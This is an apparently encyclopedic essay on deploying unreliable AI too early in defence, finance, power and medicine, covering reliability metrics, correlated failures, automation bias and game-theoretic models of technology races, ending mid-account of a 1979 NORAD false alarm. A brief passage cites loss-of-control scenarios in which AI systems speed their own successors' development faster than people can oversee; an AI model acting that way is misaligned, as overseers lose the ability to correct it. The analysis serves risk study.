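# Early deployment of unreliable AI in high-stakes sectors and its destabilising effects

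## What counts as deploying an AI system too early, and which sectors are most exposed

Premature deployment means putting an artificial intelligence (AI) system into real use before people understand its failure modes well enough, given the harm it could do there. The concern is greatest in high-stakes sectors, where one error can kill or can spread to many people or institutions. These sectors include defence, finance, power supply and medicine, where organisations use AI to sort information, recommend decisions and sometimes act on them. An outcome is destabilising if the harm spreads beyond the first error, unlike a wrong drug dose that harms one patient, and weakens peace between states, markets, essential services or public order.

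Most of these systems are either decision-support systems or AI agents. A decision-support system gathers information and proposes options, while a person formally decides. An AI agent carries out tasks in other software with limited human direction, such as moving files, placing orders or changing network settings. Many systems of both kinds now run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next.

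### Ready for one job and not for another

Whether a deployment is premature depends on what people know about how the system fails and what those failures could do in the job at hand. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares an AI system that an army uses only to scan and transliterate old archive documents with one it uses in targeting. It counts only the targeting system as high-stakes. The army could use the same software for both, but a reader can later correct a garbled archive page, while a targeting error may kill someone within minutes.

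An operator can also change how dangerous a system is without changing the model. Stix and colleagues distinguish a system's affordances (the tools and resources it can reach) from its permissions (the actions its operators authorise). For example, a system with access to a social media site may be permitted to read posts but not publish them. Each new permission increases the harm that an existing fault could do, so an organisation can make a sound deployment premature by changing a setting.

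An error rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a deployment is premature. A transcription tool that gets one word in twenty wrong may be ready for use, because everybody knows about the errors and a reader can catch them. A system that errs once in ten thousand cases may be premature if nobody can tell which cases those are and any of them could be fatal. An accident does not prove that a deployment was premature, and a badly understood system can avoid accidents for years by luck. The definition does not specify how much knowledge is enough. That depends partly on what happens without the system, since the people it would advise or replace also make mistakes, and those mistakes continue while deployment is delayed.

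### Why a high average score does not settle reliability

Reliability is how consistently a system does its task correctly under the conditions in which people use it. Developers more often report the share of test tasks that a system completed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this average leaves out most of what an engineer would want to know, and propose measuring four other properties: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and severity of failures.

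Two AI systems with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they fail. Suppose each completes 90% of a set of tasks, but one always solves the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth, while the other has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate when a system repeats one task, so the first system scores 1 and the second scores 0.64. Staff can learn which cases the first system fails and send those to a colleague, but with the second their only defence is to check everything. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave the severity of failures out of their overall score, because a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1% would still have a high average.

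Researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on two benchmarks, one of general research questions and one of simulated customer service. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability improved only a little, although newer models stated their confidence more accurately and broke fewer rules. Two benchmarks are narrow evidence, and neither resembles a hospital ward or a command post. Still, it seems right to conclude that an agent that succeeds nine times in ten and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, but unacceptable on its own.

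Long tasks are harder to complete reliably because each step adds another chance of error. If a task has N steps and a system gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of finishing without error is p^N. A system that is 99% accurate per step has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of completing 100 steps without error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the chance falls below one half at 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) develops the related point that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly improve the chance of finishing. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lifts the chance of completing 100 steps without error from 37% to about 90%, and 99.99% lifts it to 99%.

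The formula p^N is a baseline but a poor forecast, because real steps are not independent. The evidence is mixed on whether long tasks succeed more or less often than it predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that one model, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks four times as long, the formula predicts about 33%, but the model completed 22.2%, which fits the idea that an agent tends to persist in an error once it has made one. Across all ten models, however, the average fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, above the roughly 34% that the formula predicts from the short-task average.

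Whether a deployment is too early depends a great deal on whether the system can recover from errors. Wang and colleagues illustrate this using a model with invented numbers. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing beyond repair. If nothing removes errors, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If each step also brings a 25% chance of removing an existing error, about six in ten survive. Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of real multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it cannot be used to estimate how often agents recover. It does suggest that agents often fail to respond to available evidence of an error.

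An AI agent that usually succeeds at tasks of one length may almost always succeed only at much shorter ones. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that results on one suite of research-engineering tasks could be explained by a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need. Under this model, an agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks, and it reaches 99% only on tasks of about 52 seconds. Ord leaves open whether the pattern holds elsewhere. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the evaluation group METR, found a larger gap. The tasks that models of the time could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete half the time, while Ord's model gives a factor of about three. Current models handle far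 longer tasks, but METR also found that it had too little data to measure success rates as high as 95%, and high-stakes work usually requires a higher rate than that.

### How an error gets in and how it spreads

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals, and some of Waymo's self-driving cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the think tank New Lines Institute, Carchidi (2026) uses the episode to show how systems that cope well with ordinary streets can fail in unfamiliar conditions.

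The same evening illustrates correlated failure, in which many users fail in the same way at once because they rely on the same model, data or supplier. Human drivers at a dead traffic light make different mistakes and most get through, but these cars belonged to one company's fleet and responded alike. Waymo keeps remote staff to help cars in difficulty, but a backup sized for scattered faults is of little use when many cars fail at once. So many stopped so abruptly that the calls appear to have overwhelmed the staff, and the company halted its service for the day.

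A system is tightly coupled when a fault in one part reaches the others before anyone can step in. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment with 29,000 runs in which researchers corrupted the messages that AI agents sent one another. Groups arranged in a chain or hierarchy completed about 3% of their tasks, while groups whose agents could all communicate directly completed 53%, because the correct information had another route. In 21% of the failures, nothing signalled a problem at the time.

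Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes human review a weaker safeguard against unreliable AI. Wang and colleagues cite a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who felt confident while missing hidden defects. They ran generic tests but did not look for evidence that would have exposed the particular fault. Time pressure makes this worse. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that automation bias and short decision windows turn the supervision of autonomous weapons into rubber-stamping. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that, for military AI generally, merely placing a person in front of the machine does not reduce the risk.

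### What aviation and nuclear power ask for

Established engineering fields decide how much knowledge is enough by requiring assurance, which is structured evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Rabanser and colleagues give examples from aviation and nuclear power. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires the software that keeps an aircraft flying to behave the same way whenever circumstances are the same, and has manufacturers test sensors under extreme temperature, turbulence and vibration. It aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets response times for reactor computers and models thousands of ways a reactor could fail.

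Nobody can establish a figure like one in a billion through testing alone. To be 95% confident of it, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours of flight without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers therefore also analyse the design, working out what happens when each part fails and showing that something else will catch the fault.

That kind of argument is hard to make for a large neural network. Carchidi cites the safety researchers Eric Marsden and Véronique Steyer, who hold that traditional assurance techniques do not apply to such networks because their inner workings are opaque, the same input can produce different outputs, and they can change as they learn from new data. Carchidi also cites the defence analyst Mary Cummings, who argues that developers of generative AI, which includes language models, cut short the middle of the nine readiness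 levels the US Department of Defense uses to grade technologies. These levels run from basic research (1 to 3) through testing in increasingly realistic settings (4 to 6), where engineers learn from early failures, to use in the field (7 to 9). Generative AI had no sustained military research and development behind it, whereas drones had thirty years.

Carchidi acknowledges that organisations have mostly deployed language models in lower-stakes work, because testing cannot cover the range of conditions in critical settings. Stix and colleagues expect this restraint to weaken as the potential economic and strategic gains from more capable systems grow.

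### The break-in period, and superiority without security

Participants in three workshops on AI and nuclear war disagreed about a great deal, but they agreed that the riskiest time would come immediately after AI enables a new capability, such as tracking an enemy's missile launchers or advising leaders on escalation. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, held the workshops in May and June 2017. They had 16, 19 and 15 participants, drawn mainly from nuclear security and AI, and looked ahead to 2040. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), which reports on the workshops, calls this risky time the break-in period. Errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely during it, and become less likely as the technology improves and its users learn its limits.

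AI is dangerous early on partly because people misplace their trust in it. Geist and Lohn expect that once an AI system plays military wargames at a superhuman level, commanders will value its suggestions at least as highly as those of human advisers. Everyday successes, such as finding a driving route, add to this confidence but are very weak evidence of how AI would perform in nuclear war, for which no real training data exist. Workshop participants also discussed the pressure to use AI before it is mature, which comes partly from rivalry between states.

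Geist and Lohn argue that a state developing a capability in peacetime can keep improving it after it first becomes deployable, and so get through much of the break-in period without relying on it in a crisis. They suggest that the system, though still fallible, may eventually make fewer errors than people, which would make the world more stable. On this view, never deploying the system would mean giving up that added stability.

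All this rests on the judgement of a few dozen experts, and nobody has measured a break-in period for military AI. It also depends on a system staying the same long enough for people to learn how it behaves. Suppliers often replace their AI models, and each replacement may restart that period. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time because a system's reliability can also decline unnoticed as the world around it changes.

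Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, examined the same problem in military competition. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he accepts that the United States has good reason to seek technological superiority over its adversaries, but denies that superiority is the same as security. A stronger arsenal may deter attacks but not accidents, which complex, opaque and novel technologies will produce. As he said in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018), "Error is as important as malevolence." Rivals also soon acquire the same technologies, often with lower safety standards, so Danzig expects the pursuit of superiority to raise the risk of losing control even when it succeeds.

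Danzig also concedes that nobody can reliably estimate these risks, so the argument shows that superiority carries hidden risks but not that they outweigh the protection it provides. A government that fears an imminent attack could accept every premise and still choose to field the system. But it could not count the system as a pure gain in safety, or rely on human supervision to offset the added risk, since Danzig judges the benefit of keeping people "in the loop" to be small and shrinking. The report recommends designing for recovery from failure and working with opponents on shared controls and accident reporting.

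### Which sectors are most exposed

Stix and colleagues treat a use as high-stakes when a malfunction could plausibly cause severe harm and when complexity and lack of time make it likely to cascade, an idea they take from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Five questions make that test specific enough to compare one use with another:

1. Severity: how much harm could a single error do?
2. Speed: how soon does the harm follow the error?
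3. Reversibility: can anyone undo it?
4. Links: can the fault reach other systems, or do many users depend on the same one?
5. Checking: can a person with the right knowledge examine the output before it takes effect?

Nuclear decision-making is highly exposed because leaders may have only minutes to judge a false warning of attack, a missile strike cannot be undone, and an error could spread. Conventional targeting is nearly as exposed, though an error there need not spread. Automated trading systems are fast and closely linked, but money is easier to restore than lives. Engineers can restart a power station, but an outage may also disrupt water pumps, telephones and hospitals. Medical errors can be fatal, but most affect one patient at a time, and a doctor often has a chance to check the system's output. These safeguards weaken when many hospitals buy the same model or staff are too busy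 to check.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* has an overlapping list of high-stakes settings: critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. Infrastructure is a broad category, which under the European Union's cybersecurity rules includes banking and health as well as energy and transport. Stix and colleagues include AI research because systems that speed up the development of their own successors could advance faster than people can oversee them. They took the other two settings from published scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. They found only two concrete scenarios for each, so the list is better read as examples than as a ranking. They say no benefit or safeguard would justify giving AI direct control of nuclear weapons.

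*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to rank sectors by their vulnerability to AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's answers and reasons. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The experts rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to each of 24 AI risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

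The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. They gave national security median ratings of 4 to 5 for dangerous AI capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. They rated finance similarly high for fraud, for security weaknesses in AI systems and for failures of those systems. Health care had a median of 4 for overreliance and unsafe use, for loss of privacy and for discrimination. Farming, manufacturing, catering and the arts mostly scored 2 or 3.

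One of the 24 risks, "competitive dynamics", is close to premature deployment itself. It covers developers or states that race to deploy AI and so become more likely to release "unsafe and error-prone systems". The experts put the chance of this causing catastrophic harm by 2030 at 16.6% on average (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if governments and companies carried on as they were, and at 7% with pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. These estimates are opinions and may be too pessimistic. Only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity (68 of the 272 for this one), and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do.

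The sector ranking needs similar care because it averages over all 24 risks, many of which, such as disinformation and loss of privacy, have little to do with whether a system works reliably. That probably explains why the information sector ranks so high. The survey also grouped utilities with trade and transport, so it has no separate rating for electricity supply, where a single fault can stop many other services.

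## Why rival states field systems before they are safe: models of technology races

Rivalry between states is a common explanation for premature deployment. A government that would rather wait until a new system's early faults are fixed may field it anyway because it fears its opponent won't wait. Researchers have examined this explanation using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A model specifies what each side can do, what it knows and how much it values each outcome. Researchers then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. They can use these models to work out when rushing would be rational, but not how often governments actually rush.

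Nearly all models of technology races include a safety-performance trade-off, the choice between a more capable version of a technology and a safer, better understood one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives an example from the Cold War. President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This meant they could act even if they lost contact with Washington, but Eisenhower knew that someone down the chain of command might start a nuclear war by mistake.

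### The simplest race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) sets out the basic model. In its two-team form, each team is trying to build a powerful AI, has some level of capability, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its safety level is subtracted from its capability, and the team with the higher result wins and switches on its system. The chance that all goes well equals the winner's safety level, regardless of the loser's precautions, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that hits everyone.

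How much safety the teams give up depends on their enmity, meaning how bad each thinks its rival's victory would be compared with a disaster that hits both. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team is as happy with its rival's safe victory as with its own, to 1, where it considers that victory as bad as the disaster.

Suppose both teams know that one is ahead by 0.4. If enmity is 1, the laggard has nothing to lose and drops all precautions. The leader can stay in front only by cutting its safety level to 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the laggard will accept only limited risk to win, and it settles at a safety level of 0.4. The leader can then stay in front with a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so two equal teams with any enmity would abandon safety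 altogether.

In this model, close races are the most dangerous. But the teams choose only once, so they cannot wait and learn, and the better performer always wins. Later models relax both assumptions, and some reverse the result.

### Waiting, or fielding a version that is not yet safe

In the model by Stafford and colleagues, two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see. In every period, each state either waits or tries to use the technology, in any version up to its own knowledge level. Each state then has a fixed chance of moving up a level, which is 25% in the main example. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without risk of failure or disaster, so attempts at levels 1 and 2 are premature.

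An attempt can end in victory, disaster or harmless failure. After a harmless failure, the race continues. More capable versions are less likely to fail harmlessly. The risk of disaster depends on how close a version is to the limit of the state's knowledge, so it is higher for a version at that limit than for one a level below. If both states make an attempt in the same period, the one with the more capable version goes first.

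The disaster could be, for example, an AI adviser misreading intelligence and recommending a pre-emptive strike, or terrorists stealing an AI cyberweapon. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, and a disaster is worth −1 to both sides, where e is enmity. Enmity is always below 1, so each state would rather lose the race than share in a disaster.

The numbers below are only illustrative and come from a preliminary draft of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, whose abstract has been published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The draft gives the weaker version a 50% chance of failing harmlessly and the stronger version a 5% chance. A version one level below the limit of a state's knowledge carries a 5% risk of disaster. The draft varies the risk for a version at that limit, and the table sets it at 20%.

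| Attempt | Victory | Harmless failure | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker version, knowledge level 2 | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Stronger version, knowledge level 2 | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| Weaker version, knowledge level 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% |

A state at level 2 can raise its chance of winning from 45% to 75% by choosing the stronger version, but this quadruples the risk of disaster. Without a rival, it would choose neither version, because it could wait for level 3.

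When the state has a rival, its choice depends on enmity, e. If, for simplicity, the rival wins whenever an attempt fails harmlessly, the weaker version is worth −0.05 − 0.5e and the stronger −0.20 − 0.05e. When e is 0.3, these values are −0.20 and −0.215, so the state prefers the weaker version. When e is 0.6, they are −0.35 and −0.23, so it prefers the stronger. The preference changes when e passes one third.

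States stop waiting at lower levels of enmity than that. If two states at level 2 both wait, each has an even chance of mastering the technology first, so waiting is worth −e/2 to each. A state that tries the weaker version and fails harmlessly still has that prospect. Otherwise, it either wins or causes a disaster. Trying is the better choice once enmity exceeds 0.2, that is, once a state considers its rival's victory more than about a fifth as bad as a shared disaster.

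### How a safer technology can raise the risk

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a technology has become safer. In the short sum, the state with enmity of 0.3 uses the weaker version, which has a 5% risk of disaster, because the stronger one has a 20% risk. If engineers cut the stronger version's risk to 18%, its value rises to −0.195, slightly better than the weaker version's −0.20, and the state switches to it. The chance of disaster then rises from 5% to 18%, even though the technology is safer.

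The same thing happens in the full model, where one side's recklessness also puts pressure on the other. In an example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. If the risk at the limit of a state's knowledge is below about 17%, both states use their most capable versions at every stage. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back. Above 20%, the leader can hold back too, and both states use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up at level 2. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore move them from the most cautious of these strategies to the least. Stafford and colleagues always assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium, so rivals who fail to coordinate could do worse.

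Better safety has no downside when states would use the riskiest version anyway. In the short calculation, a state with enmity of 0.6 already prefers the stronger version at a 20% risk, so cutting that risk to 18% makes everyone safer. Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between moderate rivals than between bitter enemies.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes delay sharing a safety advance until it is large enough to outweigh the extra use it encourages. Researchers could also work on making a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it over a riskier one. The draft's main example is fully autonomous weapons. According to the draft, the major military powers have held back from fielding these weapons for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis, and modest safety improvements might make the remaining risk seem acceptable. This argument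 applies only where states are holding back because of the danger, so it gives no reason to withhold safety work from systems that armed forces already use.

### Why a capable laggard can be more dangerous than an equal

In the simple race, danger is greatest when the two sides are level, but Stafford and colleagues find that danger can fall when a laggard catches up. The last row of the table shows why. A state at level 1 can use only the weaker version, which is at the limit of its knowledge and so carries a 20% risk of disaster. At level 2, it could use an equally capable version with a risk of 5%. But a laggard that dreads defeat may not expect to reach level 2 before the leader wins, so it accepts the 20% risk now. The leader may then take more risk too, hoping to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

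This requires high enmity and a fair chance that the laggard's technology will work. Stafford and colleagues compare the contestants to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have little reason to cheat if they might get caught, and those far behind give up. A runner slightly behind the leaders can still win, but only by cutting a corner.

If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern under limited conditions, including a low risk of disaster for the safer choice and very slow or very fast technical progress. Their numerical examples suggest that it applies more widely. It also holds when more than two states race, when no level of knowledge is fully safe, and when a disaster hurts only the state that causes it. As an example of the last case, they cite the rapid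 modernisation of American military aircraft during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

A third country could therefore sometimes make a race safer by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues are wary of this advice, since the wrong choice would increase the danger. They think it may be better to reduce enmity, which never raises the risk in their model.

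### What rivals know about each other

Unlike the states in that model, which can see each other's progress, real states often have to guess. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Colleagues judged this improbable, but some worry lasted until the first test in 1945. The United States went ahead partly because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Albert Einstein later said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would not succeed.

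Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, extend the simple race model by comparing states that know neither side's capability, only their own, or both. They also allow for luck, so the better performer does not always win. A parameter they call decisiveness, m, determines how much a small lead counts. If one state's performance exceeds the other's by k, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−mk)), where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 98% chance when m is 20.

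Revealing capabilities can then make a race safer or more dangerous, because states compete less if they discover a wide gap but cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. On balance, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless decisiveness is high. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had warned that knowing more about a rival could raise the danger, but in their model even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Whether openness helps therefore depends on how reliably a technical lead becomes a strategic one, which nobody has measured for military AI.

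Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions affect the risk of disaster. They find that the more those precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes. Safety is then a public good, which each side is tempted to leave to the other.

### Whether a larger disaster would deter anyone

Three models from 2026 differ on whether the prospect of a sufficiently terrible disaster would frighten rivals into waiting. Two concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do all human cognitive work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. The third concerns competition between AI companies. None is about an unreliable targeting or trading system, but their reasoning can apply wherever rivals share a risk.

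Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that the size of the disaster does not change the incentive to race. Suppose that deploying AGI costs 10 and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. A safe system brings the first state to deploy it a prize of 50, while an unsafe one causes a disaster in which each state loses 200. The state that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −10. The other state gets no prize but suffers the same disaster, so it can expect −40. Each state therefore rushes to go first, even though it expects a loss. If each state would lose 400 in a disaster, the expected payoffs become −50 and −80, and the advantage of going first is still 30.

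Tan calls the range of prizes that produces this behaviour the "suicide region". Within it, deploying first is better than coming second but worse than nobody deploying. In this example, the region covers prizes from 12.5 to 62.5. Doubling the damage from a disaster raises the upper limit to 112.5, because more prizes are then too small to justify the risk but still large enough to race for. Tan expects that even a serious accident would not stop such a race, because the prize would remain.

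The conclusion depends on the assumption that if one state holds back, the other will deploy at once, with the same chance of disaster. Waiting would then neither reduce the danger nor give anyone more time to make the system safer. If both states could stay out, each would get 0 instead of −10. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation in which states choose before the race has begun. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first.

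A state has more reason to rush if it trusts its own safety standards more than its rival's. If a disaster would mean a loss of 200, and the state puts its own chance of a safe outcome at 80% and its rival's at 70%, going first seems to reduce the expected loss by 20. In this case, a larger potential disaster would strengthen the incentive to deploy.

Tan's remedies change what the winner gains or risks. In the example, neither state would deploy too early if the loser were guaranteed about 44% of the prize. Regulators could also require a developer to pay a deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed a system without a safety certificate. To remove the suicide region entirely, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to one state, which Tan concedes is impossible for a global catastrophe.

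*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause to make their system safe. A state that wins by racing has a 15% risk of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses loses speed but may still win. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. C can exceed 1, so a catastrophe can be much worse than losing the prize.

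Roussel and colleagues' formulas can be applied to a race between two equal states in which the loser gets nothing and small leads matter a lot. Both states race if C is below about 1.6. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each races or pauses according to which it expects the other to do. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. A mutual pause can therefore serve each state's own interests, although in the middle range it depends on trust.

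A pause is harder to sustain when one state is ahead of the other. Suppose C is 2, so that equal states could agree to wait. If one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it will pause whatever its rival does. The laggard will race, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, too, a state that is behind but still has a chance of winning is harder to restrain than the leader.

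The two models are more similar than they look. On the scale that Stafford and colleagues use, a C of 1.6 corresponds to enmity of about 0.39, and a C of 8.9 to about 0.10. Treating the catastrophe as worse has the same effect as treating defeat as less bad, because what matters is how bad governments consider one relative to the other.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes expert statements, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government would accept defeat to avoid a 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that competition still dominates. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

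Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two AI companies that each choose how fast to develop their technology and keep adjusting to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady, slower rate. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. They can race at full speed or develop slowly enough that their technology never gets ahead of safety knowledge.

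In one example, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the companies' top speed of 1. Racing rather than keeping pace with safety therefore adds 0.5 units of progress per unit of time. If both companies race, each gains 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 in profit growth. A company that slows down while its rival races gives up 0.5 × 2 = 1. When the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5, the companies cannot sustain a safe pace. When it is above 1, they can, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or a safe pace is possible.

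Danger leads these companies to hold back because slowing down can reduce the risk and give a rival a reason to slow down too. In Tan's model, by contrast, the rival is already about to deploy. Secrecy weakens the companies' restraint because a company that hides its progress can build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, a safe pace therefore lasts only if progress cannot stay hidden for long. Openness is useful here because it exposes cheating. The states studied by Emery-Xu and colleagues choose only once, so they cannot respond to cheating.

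Fudenberg and Koh say that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. That is a large extrapolation, because a state that falls behind may fear for its survival, whereas a company loses profits.

### Are states really in a race, and does danger make them careful?

The defence analyst Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there was no AI arms race. Rivals in an arms race build up their forces unusually fast in response to each other, and military spending on AI was then too small a share of defence budgets to qualify. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more useful for improving many military tasks than for producing one decisive weapon.

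Models with a finish line have a serious problem, because an army that gradually adopts AI in maintenance, logistics and intelligence may never reach a point at which it has won. A rival that is behind this year can catch up later, so falling behind does less damage and waiting becomes more attractive. In Roussel and colleagues' example, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the harm from a catastrophe at which equal states can agree to pause from about 1.6 to 0.8.

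Scharre nevertheless warned that belief in a race could lead competitors to cut testing and field unsafe systems. The models support this warning because a state acts on what it believes about its rival. A state that wrongly thinks its rival is close to a decisive advantage may take the same risks as it would in a real race. The claim about spending also describes the situation in 2021, before the American and Chinese armed forces sped up their adoption of AI.

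The models also treat each state as a single, rational decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that real policy comes from many people and groups with their own aims, including governing parties that want to win the next election. An official may gain from announcing a new system this year even if the country would be better off waiting. Premature deployment can therefore happen without much foreign rivalry, and reducing enmity between states would not necessarily prevent it.

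Another objection is that danger can make people more careful. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which great powers do not fight each other directly. Their main hypothesis is that such wars encourage hasty deployment, because delay does more harm during a fight. But they also consider that a failure in war can be so damaging, militarily and politically, that leaders may prefer to introduce reliable systems slowly.

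Kempkey and colleagues list this as one of their main uncertainties. They say the most speculative part of their work is their analysis of how war might lead to a loss of control over AI, and they do not estimate the size of the effect. They also doubt whether these wars would add much to the pressure from ordinary competition.

Their objection concerns a central assumption of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, that the riskier version is more likely to succeed. An unproven system may perform well in demonstrations but badly in the field. Suppose the stronger version in the table failed harmlessly 40% of the time instead of 5%. It would then win only 40% of the time, compared with 45% for the weaker version, and would still carry four times the risk of disaster. A state that knew this would never choose the stronger version, however much it feared its rival, but a state that had skipped the field trials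 that would have revealed the failures could choose it by mistake.

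## False attack warnings and the Patriot missile's friendly fire, 1979–2003

Armed forces relied on automated systems with serious faults long before modern AI. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built computer networks to warn of a nuclear attack, because they would have little time to react. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries, and one launched from a submarine can arrive sooner. Between 1979 and 1983, these networks falsely reported several attacks, but officers recognised each error before anyone launched a weapon. In Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft after misidentifying them as enemy missiles, killing three people.

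### A simulated attack on the live system

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian organisation, collects data from satellites and radars and warns other command posts of an attack. In the 1970s, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff made NORAD adopt the same computers as other commands, although NORAD had concluded they would be inadequate. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the US government for Congress, agreed with NORAD. According to GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981), the Air Force nevertheless accepted the "deficient system" in September 1979, and several significant warning failures followed.

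The timing of the false alarms fits a break-in period, but the choice of computers may not explain them. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributes them to too few software checks on outgoing messages and to faulty procedures, including testing software on the same system that handled real warnings.

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from one of these tests appeared on the live warning screens, showing more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained the episode to President Carter in a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a covering note by Odom, a White House aide. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, had noticed that something was wrong, because they received some data directly from satellites and radars, which were working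 normally and had detected nothing.

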